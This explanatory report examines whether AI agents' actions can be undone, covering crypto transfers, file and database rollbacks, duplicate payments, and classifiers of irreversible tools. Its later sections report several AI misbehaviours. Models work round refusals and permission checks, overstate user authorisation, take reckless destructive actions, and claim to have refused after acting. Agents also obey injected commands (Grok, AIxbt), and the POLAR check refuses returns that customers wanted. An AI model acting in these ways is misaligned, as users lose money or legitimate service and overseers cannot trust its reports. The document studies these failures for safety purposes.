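The Ethereum Foundation's *Fast Confirmation Rule* can indicate sooner, in about 13 seconds, that a block will stay, if the network delivers messages on time and no attacker is too powerful. Edgington hopes to cut the time to finality itself to around ten seconds, in stages that might begin in 2027. Solana, the chain on which the agent Lobstar Wilde made its mistaken transfer, took about 12.8 seconds to reach finality in July 2026, according to Everstake (2026), a company that runs validators.

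A sender cannot withdraw a confirmed Ethereum transaction during the 16 minutes before it becomes final. The network sometimes drops a recent block by accident, but the transactions in it usually return to the queue and enter a later block. Faster finality would therefore not make it harder for users to recover coins they sent to the wrong address.

### Why the ledger doesn't correct mistakes

Nodes check that the signature is valid and that the sender has the coins. They can't check whether the address is the one the sender meant to pay. Many addresses contain a checksum, a few extra characters that expose most typing errors, but an address copied from the wrong line of a spreadsheet passes every check.

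People also send coins to the wrong address. In May 2022, the JUNO blockchain's community voted to move $36 million to an address that contained an error, so the coins went to the wrong place (Wang, Wang and Boneh, 2022, *ERC-20R and ERC-721R*).

Smart contracts are programs stored on a blockchain that can hold coins and pay them out. Marino and Juels (2025) explain in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors of AI Harm* that in most cases not even the creator can alter such a program once it is running. If a bug lets a stranger withdraw everything, the blockchain's nodes treat the withdrawal as valid because the code allowed it. An address also doesn't show who owns it, so the sender of a mistaken payment may not know whom to ask for a refund.

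If an agent deletes the only copy of a private key, the coins stay on the ledger but nobody can spend them, just as nobody can read encrypted data once its key is lost. In its June 2026 terms for wallets that customers control themselves, Stripe (2026) warns that it may be unable to restore the keys or the assets.

### How money has come back

Owners sometimes recover lost coins, but usually through a later transaction or a change to the balances that leaves the original transaction on the ledger.

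| Way back | When it is possible | Who decides | Is the original transaction still on the ledger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Before a block includes the transaction | The sender | No, it never took effect |
| Voluntary return | At any time | The recipient | Yes |
| Freeze by an issuer | While the money is in a token that has an issuer | The issuer, often at the request of a court or the police | Yes |
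| Change agreed by the community | While the coins are within reach and most users agree | The people who run the nodes | Usually |

The only way to cancel a pending transaction is to replace it. The sender signs a second transaction that uses the same coins (on Ethereum, the same sequence number), pays a higher fee and sends the money to herself. Whoever builds the next block normally chooses the transaction with the higher fee. On Ethereum the sender may have only seconds to do this, so replacement mostly helps when a transaction is stuck because its fee was too low.

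The recipient of a confirmed transfer can choose to return the money. In May 2026 an attacker tricked Grok, xAI's chatbot, into ordering a transfer of tokens worth $150,000 to $200,000 from a wallet linked to its account. The wallet service, Bankr, said that 80% came back. The remaining 20% was still in dispute. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports the token community's claim that the attacker offered to return the money only after its members had obtained his personal details. According to CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, recovery after a signed transfer depends on counterparties, public pressure or the police.

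Stablecoins are tokens that a company issues and promises to redeem, usually for a dollar each. The two largest are USDT, from Tether, and USDC, from Circle. Both companies can freeze the coins at an address by adding it to a blocklist in the token's contract. Tether can also destroy the frozen coins and issue new ones to the victim. Marino and Juels doubt that these powers are very effective, since stablecoins remain popular with money launderers. The companies use these powers mainly against crime and sanctions violations, and Circle generally acts only when the law requires it. A user whose agent has sent 500 USDC to the wrong address probably can't get the coins frozen.

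### What freezing recovered after the Bybit theft

In February 2025 thieves whom the FBI linked to North Korea took about $1.5 billion, mostly in ether, from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. Employees had approved what looked like a routine transfer, but the attackers had tampered with the software that displayed it.

The ledger showed every step the money took, and investigators and other companies helped trace it. Two months later, Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said that of a total of $1.4 billion, about 69% was still traceable, 28% had "gone dark" and less than 4% was frozen. The frozen part comes to about $54 million.

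Freezing recovered so little because ether has no issuer that could freeze it. A company could stop the money only when the thieves moved it through a token or exchange that the company controlled. The team behind the cmETH token recovered one of the smaller stolen holdings, 15,000 units worth about $43 million. Bybit covered its customers' losses itself.

### When a community changes the ledger

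In June 2016 an attacker used a bug in The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum, to drain about 3.6 million ether, then worth roughly $50–60 million. The fund's rules kept the attacker from withdrawing the money for several weeks, and Ethereum's users spent that time arguing about what to do. In July most of them installed new software that moved the fund's ether, including the stolen part, to a contract from which investors could withdraw their share.

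The new software changed balances at one chosen block and left the earlier blocks alone, so the theft is still recorded on the ledger. This is probably why Edgington can write that a community rewriting history "has never happened on Ethereum", although people often describe the balance change that way.

Some users rejected the change because they thought the code's result should stand. They kept running the old software, and their version survives as a separate currency, Ethereum Classic, in which the attacker kept the coins. Few miners worked on this chain, which made it easier to attack in the way Nakamoto had described. In January 2019 attackers built a longer chain and took back confirmed payments worth about $1.1 million, according to the exchange Coinbase.

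Bitcoin's users have dropped confirmed blocks on purpose. In August 2010 somebody exploited a bug to create 184 billion bitcoins, although the rules allow only 21 million. Developers released a fix within hours, and miners rebuilt the chain from the block before the faulty one.

Bitcoin was tiny at the time, and the thief couldn't yet move The DAO's ether. After the Bybit theft, some traders called for a similar rescue, but Ethereum's developers rejected the idea. The thieves had started moving the ether at once, and reversing the transfers would have disrupted many unrelated payments. A blockchain community is unlikely to reverse transactions for one user whose agent made a mistake.

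### Agents that lost their coins

In February 2026 Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave a trading agent called Lobstar Wilde an X account and a Solana wallet with about $50,000 in SOL, Solana's currency. Three days later, an X user told the agent that his uncle had caught tetanus from a lobster and needed 4 SOL for treatment. The agent tried to send him the same value in a token called LOBSTAR, about 52,439 tokens, but sent 52,439,283, or 5% of all the LOBSTAR in existence, according to *"Uncle was pinched by a lobster" tricked out of 440,000 dollars* (Chloe, 2026).

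Anyone can check the number of tokens on the public ledger, but their value in dollars is harder to state.

- Sikder (2026), in *AI Crypto Bot "Accidentally" Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*, puts it at roughly $250,000 at the moment of the transfer.
- ForkLog reported $440,000 after the price had risen, and the OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) gives $441,000.
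- The recipient got only about $40,000, according to Chloe, because selling so many tokens at once pushed their price down.

Marino and Juels write that the agent meant to tip $100 in SOL and that its mistake raised the price of SOL by 32%. The news reports contradict the first claim, and the second is implausible for a currency as large as SOL.

Even a willing recipient could not have fully undone the transfer by handing over the $40,000, because the price of LOBSTAR recovered and buying back 52 million tokens would have cost several hundred thousand dollars.

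According to Pash, as summarised by Chloe, an error forced the agent to restart. It recovered its personality from its logs but not its record of the wallet, so it treated its whole holding as a small budget. An X user suggested that the agent had also misread a number from the token's software, which would explain why the amount was almost exactly a thousand times too large.

Agents also lose coins to theft. Marino and Juels cite AIxbt, an agent that sent about $100,000 of its ether to an attacker who had slipped commands into its input.

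### Adding an undo window

Since the chain itself won't take a payment back, some designers delay the moment at which the recipient really owns the money.

A time lock holds a transfer for a set period, during which the owner can cancel it. Wang and colleagues describe a proposed Bitcoin vault in which the owner has 24 hours to complete or reverse a withdrawal with a second key. This could suit agents, because the agent could hold the key that starts a payment while the user keeps the one that cancels it. The protection fails if a thief gets the second key, if the user is tricked into confirming a bad payment, or if nobody checks the pending payments within a day. A shop also has no reason to ship goods until the 24 hours are over.

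Escrow lets a third party decide whether to refund a payment. Circle's *Refund Protocol* is a smart contract that holds a stablecoin payment for a fixed period, during which an arbiter can approve a refund but never holds the money. After that period, the recipient can withdraw the payment. CryptoSlate's *Circle introduces Refund Protocol to enable dispute resolution in stablecoin payments* lists the drawbacks that Circle concedes, including dishonest arbiters and money that sits idle.

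Circle has also raised the idea of reversals for fraud on Arc, its own blockchain, if all parties agree. According to Unlock Blockchain, these would be counter-payments rather than rollbacks, so they would be compensating transactions in Gray's sense. In Circle's existing payment service, refunds go to whatever address the merchant supplies, not automatically to the wallet that paid, so an agent handling refunds could also send them to the wrong address.

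Wang and colleagues go further and propose tokens with reversal built in. Their design allows disputes for a short period, say four days.

1. The victim files a request with evidence and a deposit, which she loses if the judges reject the request.
2. A panel of judges takes a day or two to decide whether to freeze the tokens.
3. Both sides present their evidence, which may take weeks or months.
4. The contract either returns the tokens or releases them.

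The thief may have moved the tokens to other addresses before the freeze. Suppose a thief takes 1,000 tokens, keeps 500 and sends 250 to each of two other addresses. The contract freezes 500 at the thief's address and 250 at each of the other two, even if one of them belongs to an honest exchange.

The objection to all of these designs is that they move the uncertainty from the sender to the recipient. If Alice received reversible tokens yesterday and wants to sell them to Bob for ordinary ether, Bob will wait until the four days are over, because the tokens might still go back to an earlier owner. He can trade at once only if he pays in another reversible token, since he could then reverse his own side too. Wang and colleagues conclude that "reversibility is viral", meaning that once a few important tokens have it, others will adopt it to avoid the delay. It seems just as likely that sellers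 will prefer tokens that settle at once.

*R-Pool and Settlement Markets for Recoverable ERC-20R Tokens* (2023) proposes a market where recipients who don't want to wait can swap unsettled tokens for settled ones. But the buyer of unsettled tokens can't be sure whether somebody will dispute them, and would presumably charge for that risk.

The judges exist to protect recipients from dishonest senders. An earlier design let the sender recall a payment within 30 days, so a customer could take her money back on day 28, after the work was done. But judges who look for theft may not help someone whose agent made a mistake, because the victim has to show that the transfer was unauthorised. Lobstar Wilde's transfer came from its own wallet, with a valid signature.

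## Can undoing an action cause new harm?

Reversing a token transfer can hurt an exchange that accepted the tokens in good faith. Undoing an agent's changes to files, databases or orders can also hurt people who had no part in the mistake, and sometimes does more damage than the mistake itself.

### Erasing later work

The simplest way to undo a bad edit is to restore a saved copy of the whole file, but that copy lacks everything people have written since. In the shared contract whose payment terms the agent changed from thirty days to ninety, a colleague might later correct the delivery address. If the user then restores the old copy, it fixes the payment terms but brings back the wrong address. The colleague may not find out until a delivery goes to the wrong place. Restoring the shop's database in place would have erased 900 orders in the same way.

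Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of undoing an agent's edit to a text file. The first restored the whole file. The second restored it only if nobody had changed it since the agent's edit. The third, a three-way merge, tried to reverse the agent's edit and keep everyone else's.

| Later edit by somebody else | Restore the whole file | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
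| None | Reverses the agent's edit | Reverses the agent's edit | Reverses the agent's edit |
| In another paragraph | Reverses the agent's edit and erases the later one | Leaves both edits in place | Reverses the agent's edit and keeps the later one |
| On the same line | Erases the later edit | Leaves both edits in place | Leaves both edits in place |

Each combination gave the same result on all four versions of the file, which had different characters and line endings. Restoring the whole file therefore erased the later work in all eight tests that included any.

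A three-way merge compares the file as the agent left it with the current file, to find the colleague's changes, and with the copy from before the agent's edit, to find the changes needed to reverse that edit. If the two sets of changes are in different places, the merge applies both, so the contract gets its thirty days back and keeps the corrected address. If the colleague has meanwhile changed "ninety" to "sixty", both sets affect the same line and the merge leaves the decision to a person. That seems right, since software can't determine whether the colleague wanted sixty days or was only trying to reduce ninety.

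A merge compares only text, so it can miss conflicts in meaning. If the colleague had added "interest is due from day 91" in another paragraph, the merge would restore the thirty days and keep that sentence, and the two terms would conflict.

Waghmare and Sufi also tested the usual ways to undo a Git commit and a database change, with two versions of each scenario. For Git they used a "soft reset", which moves the project's history back by one commit without changing the files. It normally restored everything they measured but failed in two situations.

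- **An unfinished merge.** When a programmer is combining two lines of work, Git keeps small marker files that record which other line is involved. Committing completes the merge and removes the markers. The soft reset brought back the files but not the markers, so the next commit would look like ordinary work, with no link to the other line.
- **A later commit.** If a colleague had committed after the agent, going back by one commit removed the colleague's commit from the history and left the agent's in place. The colleague's file was still on the disk.

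In the database test, a tool created a table, and somebody then added a row to it. Deleting the table undid the tool's action but also erased the row. The database then matched its state before the tool ran, so a program that checked the undo by comparing the two states would have reported success.

A check just before the undo prevented these losses. In the Git and table tests, the undo stopped if anything had changed since the agent's action. For a changed row, Waghmare and Sufi put the check inside the undo command. After an agent raises a price from $20 to $25, the command sets it back to $20 only if it is still $25. If a colleague has since changed it to $27, the command does nothing. But the check can't distinguish a price nobody has touched from one a colleague has reviewed and decided to leave at $25.

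These are small tests on made-up files and databases, chosen to probe particular weaknesses. Restoring an old copy always erases newer text, so the eight-out-of-eight result doesn't show how often real users lose edits this way. In every test, the later edit was also finished before the undo began. In a busy shared folder, somebody could save a change between the check and the restore, and the restore would erase it.

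### When the restored record is wrong

Suppose a shop's agent emails a supplier to order 500 boxes and notes the order in the stock file. The user dislikes some of the agent's other changes to the file and restores yesterday's copy. The file now shows no boxes on order, but the supplier is still sending them. Whoever checks the file next may order 500 more.

Engineers faced this problem when restarting networks of computers after a crash. A survey of recovery methods by Elnozahy and colleagues uses a test that Strom and Yemini proposed in 1985. By that test, recovery is correct if the system's internal state agrees with what outsiders saw it do before the failure.

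Inside one network, engineers can pass this test by rolling back more computers. If computer A is rolled back to before it sent a message, computer B has to be rolled back to before it received that message. The rollbacks can spread until every computer is back at the start, which engineers call the domino effect. But nobody can roll back a supplier or a customer, so Elnozahy and colleagues treat the outside world as one more computer that never fails and can't be rolled back.

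Before a system sends a message outside, it must make sure that it can recover the state from which it sends the message, whatever fails afterwards. Ensuring this is called the output commit problem. For example, a cash machine's computer should permanently save a $40 withdrawal before the machine pays out the cash. If it pays first and crashes before saving, it restarts with the $40 still in the customer's account. The system should also save incoming messages, because a customer whose order disappears in a crash may not send it again.

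This protection slows every outside message a little. Strom and Yemini's technique, described in the patent *Optimistic recovery in a distributed processing system*, delays only those messages. Computers in the network can act on one another's messages before saving them, but a message to the outside waits until the system has saved everything that led to it.

Saving the state first helps after a crash, but not when a user deliberately rewinds an agent, because the rewind discards a correctly saved state. Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), a set of tools for building agents, has this kind of rewind. According to ADK's *Rewind sessions for agents*, it keeps the rewound requests in a log for auditing but no longer sends them to the model. A developer could find the order for 500 boxes in the log, but the model would not see it.

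Brown and Patterson dealt with this problem on their rewindable email server. Their software sat between the users and the server and recorded each user's requests, such as "delete this message". After the administrator rewound and repaired the server, the software repeated the recorded requests. It also kept a fingerprint of what each user had seen the first time and compared it with the new result.

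If a message that someone had seen was now different or missing, the software put a note in that person's mailbox apologising and explaining the change. It didn't leave notes about new messages or changes in order. If a user had deleted a message after reading it, and its text had since changed, the software could cancel the deletion and tell the user, because the reason for deleting it might no longer apply.

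Rejected mail was harder to handle. Suppose a wrong setting makes the server reject a customer's emailed order and notify her, so she phones in the order instead. If the administrator later rewinds the server, fixes the setting and delivers the email, the shop may fill the order twice. Brown and Patterson's software therefore never delivered a message after its sender had received a final rejection. To leave time for repairs, it first sent a provisional notice and typically waited four hours before making the rejection final.

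Their server was a prototype, tested with simulated users. With 10,000 users, rewinding half an hour of mail took almost ten minutes, and the replay ran only about 1.3 times as fast as the mail had originally arrived. They didn't test whether real people would accept the apologies, though they pointed out that users already accept similar notes from virus filters.

The method also depends on knowing every kind of request in advance. Brown and Patterson defined 13 kinds for email, with rules for comparing the results and making up for differences, but there is no such list for an agent that can run any shell command.

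### Doing the same thing twice

An agent may also repeat an action after a rollback. Suppose a shop's agent charges a customer $40 for order 1042, and the system then restores the agent to a point before the charge. The instruction to charge the customer is still in the conversation, but the record of the charge is gone, so the agent is likely to charge her again.

This can happen without anyone choosing to rewind, because agent frameworks also restore agents after crashes. ADK's *Resume stopped agents* describes an agent that has finished with tools A and B when tool C fails. ADK restores the saved results of A and B and runs C again. But C may already have done its work, for instance if a payment went through and the connection dropped before the confirmation arrived. *Resume stopped agents* warns that tools run at least once and may run more than once, and it advises developers to add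 a duplicate check to any tool that makes purchases.

LangGraph, a widely used framework from LangChain, divides an agent's work into steps. According to LangChain's *Durable execution*, an interrupted agent resumes from the beginning of its current step, not from the line where it stopped. If one step charges a customer and then writes a receipt, a crash while writing the receipt leads to a second charge when the agent resumes. LangChain advises developers to wrap each such operation separately so that the framework saves its result and doesn't repeat it.

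Even asking a person for approval can make an agent repeat an action. LangChain warns that when a LangGraph agent resumes after pausing for an answer, it reruns any code that came before the pause in that step. A step that emails a customer about her refund and then asks a manager to approve the refund would email her twice.

AWS lets developers of long-running programs choose whether a step runs at least once or at most once. The default, at least once, suits work that is safe to repeat. For card charges and text messages, AWS recommends at most once, but then the step may not run at all. If the program crashes just before the charge, the card isn't charged until someone notices.

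Payment services offer a better solution, the idempotency key, an identifier that a program sends with a request so that the service carries out a repeated request only once. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* describes how the payment company handles these keys. An ordinary program could use one like this:

1. The program creates a random key and saves it with order 1042.
2. It asks Stripe to charge $40 and sends the key with the request.
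3. Stripe charges the card and stores its reply under the key, but the connection drops before the reply arrives.
4. The program restarts, finds the saved key and sends the same request again.
5. Stripe finds the key and returns the stored reply without charging the card again.

This fails if the language model writes the key as part of its tool call, because the only copy is then in the conversation. Restoring the agent to a point before the charge removes the key, and the model writes a new one. Stripe treats the request as a new payment, and the customer pays $80. Stripe suggests random keys, which keep separate payments apart, but the second key will then almost certainly differ from the first.

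A program that created a random key and didn't save it would have the same trouble. But engineers can usually design ordinary programs to repeat themselves exactly, and the patent on Strom and Yemini's technique assumes that they have done so. A model may produce different text each time, even from the same conversation. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) found duplicate actions in all ten trials where they restored an agent to an earlier checkpoint, and in none of the ten trials without a restore.

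### Keys and logs that survive a rollback

The program that runs the agent, not the model, should therefore create the key. A post on tianpan.co (2026) recommends building it from the run and step identifiers, which the program stores. If run 318 stops at step 4, the program can create the key `318-4` again when the run resumes, and Stripe returns the first result. According to the post, this also prevents a second charge when a pause for approval makes a step run twice.

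The method can fail if the restored model takes its steps in a different sequence. The charge that was step 4 may now be step 5, which gets a new key, so the customer could be charged twice. A key based on the customer's order, such as `charge-order-1042`, avoids this, but a legitimate second charge for that order then needs its own key.

A user may also rewind because she wants a different result, say a charge of $35 instead of $40. If the agent sends the new charge with the same idempotency key, Stripe returns an error because the amount has changed. The error shows that the customer has already paid $40, so the right correction is a $5 refund.

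Keys don't always prevent an action from being repeated. In the older version of its programming interface, Stripe may delete a key after 24 hours, and it then treats a repeated request as new. Rewinding a conversation from last week could therefore cause a second charge even with the right key. Many services don't accept keys. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, by Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, proposes a standard way to send them over the web, but it was still a draft in October 2026.

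For other actions, the program running the agent can keep a list of outside effects. The list must be stored outside the files being rolled back, because a list in the project folder would revert with them. The program should write one entry before each action and another when the result arrives. If it crashes in between, the list will contain an entry with no result, which means the action may have happened.

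In that case, retrying without checking may create a duplicate, and not retrying may mean the action never happens. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a safer approach, treating the result as uncertain until the service confirms it. For order 1042, the program would search Stripe for an existing charge before making another. This works only if the service offers such a search and its records are up to date.

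The list should include corrections too. If the system restores an agent to a point before it refunded the customer, the agent may refund her again. *Cordon* (2026), a design that applies transactions to agents, keeps a permanent record that separates completed, abandoned, pending and compensated effects. It also helps to note which instruction led to each effect. *Always-On Agents* argues that outside commitments must stay traceable to the records that authorised them.

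After a restore, the program needs to show the model the list of completed actions. ADK already has this information in its log of rewound requests. If the next prompt included "order 1042 charged, 500 boxes ordered", the agent could take both actions into account. But a model can overlook a line in its prompt, so payments still need a key that the service checks.

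## Can software tell in advance which actions are irreversible?

An agent's software can save a copy, hold back a message or ask a person first, but only if it identifies the risky tool call before running it. The only information it has is the tool's name, the arguments and sometimes a description by the tool's maker. That often isn't enough to tell whether anyone can undo the call.

### Names, arguments and circumstances

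If an AI agent uses one tool to send all its SQL commands to a database, the tool's name doesn't show whether a command will delete data. The same tool can run `SELECT * FROM orders`, which reads a shop's orders, or `DELETE FROM orders`, which removes them. Checking the command's first word isn't safe either. Waghmare and Sufi point out that a `SELECT` can call a function stored in the database, and that function may delete rows.

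Shell commands are harder to sort. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) studies software that checks agents' commands against written policies, including one on permanent deletion. That policy has to name `find -delete`, although plain `find` only lists files. It also has to cover `rsync`, Python scripts that remove files, and tools that delete emails or comments.

Even with the complete command, software may not be able to tell whether an action can be undone. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes a software team whose two agents each sent `DROP TABLE` to a production system. The team lost nothing, because a developer had just created both tables as scratch tables and meant to rebuild them. But none of the team's controls could distinguish a scratch table from a critical one before the command ran.

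Closing a browser tab is another example. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into five versions of a test page, each of which kept the text in a different way, then closed the tab and reopened it with the browser's restore function.

| How the page kept the draft | Chromium 158 | Firefox 160 | Safari 18.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text box, not saved | Whole draft | Whole draft | Nothing |
| Rich text editor, not saved | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
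| Text box, saved in storage meant to last as long as the tab | Whole draft | Whole draft | Nothing |
| Text box, saved in lasting storage after the first edit only | Whole draft | Whole draft | First edit only |
| Text box, saved in lasting storage at every change | Whole draft | Whole draft | Whole draft |

The recovery method mattered too. Opening the page's address in a new tab, instead of restoring the old one, returned the whole draft only in the last version. Safari ran as an ordinary desktop program, while the other two browsers ran without a visible window, so the difference may not come from the browsers alone. In any case, a single rating for "close tab" would be wrong for some of these pages.

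### What MCP hints can express

MCP lets a tool's maker attach hints about whether the tool is read-only, whether it may be destructive, and whether it deals with outside systems (the "open-world" hint). If the maker leaves these hints out, the tool counts by default as one that may destroy things and deal with outside systems. The standard includes a warning against relying on hints from an untrusted source, since a careless or malicious maker can label a deletion tool read-only.

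A tool's maker can't use the hints to state which action reverses a call, who may carry it out, what it costs or how long it stays possible. A tool that cancels a hotel room, which the guest can rebook for a small fee, gets the same "destructive" label as a tool that wipes a backup. The label also applies to the whole tool, so the SQL tool is marked "destructive" even when the agent only uses it to read data.

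Waghmare and Sufi converted the hints into their five classes, which run from R0 (no effect) to R4 (irreversible). They put read-only tools in R0 and other tools in R4 if they were open-world, R3 if they were closed and destructive, and R1 if they were closed and not destructive. No combination of hints gives R2, the class for actions that someone can compensate for at a known cost.

### A registry of 536 tools

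They compared the result with a registry in which they had rated 536 real tools from 20 MCP servers. They found hints to compare for 481 of the tools. Sufi also reviewed the ratings of 150 tools and settled on a class for 148.

| Registry class | Tools | Share of registry | Hints gave the same class | Reviewer gave the same class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | 333 | 62.1% | 280 of 303 | 28 of 34 |
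| R1, restorable | 31 | 5.8% | 7 of 28 | 1 of 31 |
| R2, compensable | 18 | 3.4% | 0 of 13 | 5 of 16 |
| R3, hard to recover | 39 | 7.3% | 3 of 39 | 11 of 33 |
| R4, irreversible | 115 | 21.5% | 73 of 98 | 30 of 34 |
| All | 536 | 100% | 363 of 481 | 75 of 148 |

The hints distinguish read-only tools from tools that change something quite well, but among the tools that change something, they match the registry less than half the time (83 of 178). In 85 of the 118 mismatches overall, the hints implied a higher class than the registry's, which would mostly lead to unnecessary questions for users. In the other 33, they implied a lower one. Ten tools that the registry rates irreversible had hints that made them look read-only.

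The registry is a draft that its makers prepared with AI help, so a mismatch doesn't prove that the hint is wrong. The review gives more reason to doubt the registry. Although Sufi co-wrote the study and approved AI-proposed ratings in batches for 139 of the 148 tools, only 75 of his ratings matched the registry's. He rated 67 tools higher and six lower.

The 51% match rate probably makes the registry look worse than it is, because the review deliberately included every R1 and R2 tool, and these are rare. If the results were weighted to the registry's actual mix of tools, about 74% of the labels would match. The disagreement is mostly in the middle classes. The reviewer kept the label "restorable" for only one of 31 tools.

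Many of the disagreements came from different assumptions about whether an outsider might have seen the change and who was allowed to reverse it. Both depend on a particular company's set-up, which a tool's documentation doesn't describe, so two careful reviewers could rate the same tool differently and each be right about a different company.

The 21.5% is a share of tools, and it is weak evidence of how often agents do something irreversible, because the registry counts each tool once however often agents use it. Suppose a coding agent has 100 tools, 21 of them irreversible. In one job it reads files 150 times, edits them 49 times and publishes the result once. Only the last of those 200 calls is irreversible, or 0.5%, even though 21% of the agent's tools are. The 21.5% can therefore be consistent with Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of calls appeared irreversible.

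### Searching for a way back

*POLAR*, published in October 2026, describes a program that checks each proposed change by looking for a way to reverse it.

1. A person who knows the business declares in advance how each tool's effects can be reversed. A tool may have an exact inverse, an inverse that works only under some condition, or a compensating action with a named loss. The person can also declare that the tool uses up something irreplaceable or affects the outside world.
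2. When the agent proposes a change, the program looks up these declarations and assembles a sequence of reversing steps. It checks any conditions against the current records.
3. Each step gets a score from 0 to 1. An exact inverse scores *w*, a weight for how confident the person is in the declaration. A conditional inverse also scores *w* if its condition holds, and 0 otherwise. A compensating action scores *w* × (1 − loss). The last two kinds score 0.
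4. The whole sequence gets the score of its weakest step. If that is below 0.80, or the program finds no sequence, it refuses the call and sends a fixed refusal instead.

Suppose an airline's agent proposes to add a bag to a booking and move the passenger to another flight. The agent can remove the bag until check-in opens, and that step has a weight of 0.95. Moving the passenger back means paying a fare difference, which the airline's expert has declared as a loss of 0.3. That step has a weight of 0.9, so it scores 0.9 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.63. The sequence gets the lower of the two scores, min(0.95, 0.63) = 0.63, so the program blocks it. If the declared loss had been 0.1, the second step would have scored 0.81 and the program would have allowed the sequence.

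The weakest-step rule prevents many safe steps from masking an irreversible one, but it ignores how uncertainty accumulates across steps. A sequence of twenty steps that each score 0.85 also scores 0.85 and passes. If each step had an independent 85% chance of working, all twenty would work only about 4% of the time. The program also never tests the sequence it finds, so a mistaken declaration can let an irreversible call through.

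*POLAR* reports tests with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. With the check, average task reward, a score between 0 and 1 for completing tasks correctly, rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. The gains were largest for weaker models at the airline, where Llama 3.1 8B went from 0.291 to 0.473. Stronger models often did worse. Qwen3.5-27B, which scored highest without the check, scored lower with it in all three businesses, and GPT-OSS-120B fell from 0.455 to 0.213 at the retailer.

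At the retailer, the program mostly refused returns and exchanges, which it treated as effects on the outside world. Customers may well have asked for them, and refusing would explain much of the lost reward. Whether an action can be undone is a separate question from whether the user wants it. It is also hard to tell what the user wants because, as *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) points out, users rarely list what is off limits, and agents have to infer it.

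A further test casts doubt on the airline gains. The researchers switched off every kind of reversal except exact inverses, which the airline's tools lacked, so the program refused nearly every change. Reward still rose by 0.087, about the same as the 0.080 with the full method. A weak agent that often makes wrong changes may simply do better when the program blocks its changes. Neither figure measures how much harm the program prevented.

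### How well models judge for themselves

A language model can use context that a fixed declaration leaves out, such as what the user said ten messages earlier. It can also be confidently wrong, as when the Replit agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in simulated workplaces with email, messaging, web browsing and sales software. The tasks were deliberately tricky, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking items and complicated permissions, but every task could be completed safely. Each model was tested with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions on when the agent must stop and get the user's approval. The policy is on by default for users.

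| Unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorised message to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The older model improved greatly when given written instructions on when to ask for permission, which suggests that some of its errors came from not knowing when it needed to. Without such instructions, Astra made far fewer errors than the older model did. Its remaining errors are mostly payments and leaks, and backups can't reverse a leak.

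The tests are tricky on purpose, so the percentages don't predict how often agents fail in ordinary use. OpenAI also cautions that a model with no failures in a test may still be unreliable elsewhere.

OpenAI also tested what models do after being blocked. In Codex, a second model reviews certain commands and can refuse them. After a refusal, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around it in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command, while Astra did so in none. When the obstacle was a warning in the workplace software, such as an "access denied" error, Sol looked for another way to do the task in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

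Newer models aren't always more careful. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 went beyond what users intended in coding tasks more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely.

Recognising a risky action doesn't always prevent it. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Analysis of the model's internal activity indicated that it represented these actions as transgressive while carrying them out. If so, being better at identifying irreversible actions would not have stopped it.

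The successor, Mythos 5.1, ignored explicit limits in fewer cases than previous models, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). But it is somewhat more likely than Claude Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it can't verify. In under 0.01% of monitored outputs, Anthropic also found it working round safety filters or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had allowed.

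### Knowing when to stop

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, one version is fine to carry out, and the other has a single change that makes going ahead wrong, such as a missing detail or conflicting evidence. A model passes a pair only if it carries out the first version and refuses or asks a question on the second, so a model that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

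The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%. On average, the models completed 80.6% of the tasks they should have done but held back on only 59.1% of the tasks they shouldn't have done.

They were no more careful when an action would change something. They held back correctly in 58.5% of tasks that involved a change, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and in 61.8% of tasks that only asked for information.

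Some models acted before checking whether they should. When told to cancel a flight and rebook under contradictory conditions, seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction, which would have left a real passenger without a seat. In another task, three models tried to send a $5 million bank transfer, which failed only because the simulated account's balance was too low. In 2.6% of the runs where they should have held back, models carried out the action and then claimed to have refused. A user who trusted that claim might not try to undo the action until it was too late.

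In tasks where the warning sign appeared partway through, 74% of the failures came after the model had seen it, so more information would not have helped in those cases.

These results don't cover models newer than the generation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, and OpenAI's figures suggest that Astra would do better. But Liu and colleagues found that models don't always get better at holding back as they improve in general. Newer Claude and Gemini models improved at it by 13 and 22 percentage points, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at finishing tasks but worse at holding back.

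### The cost of asking a person

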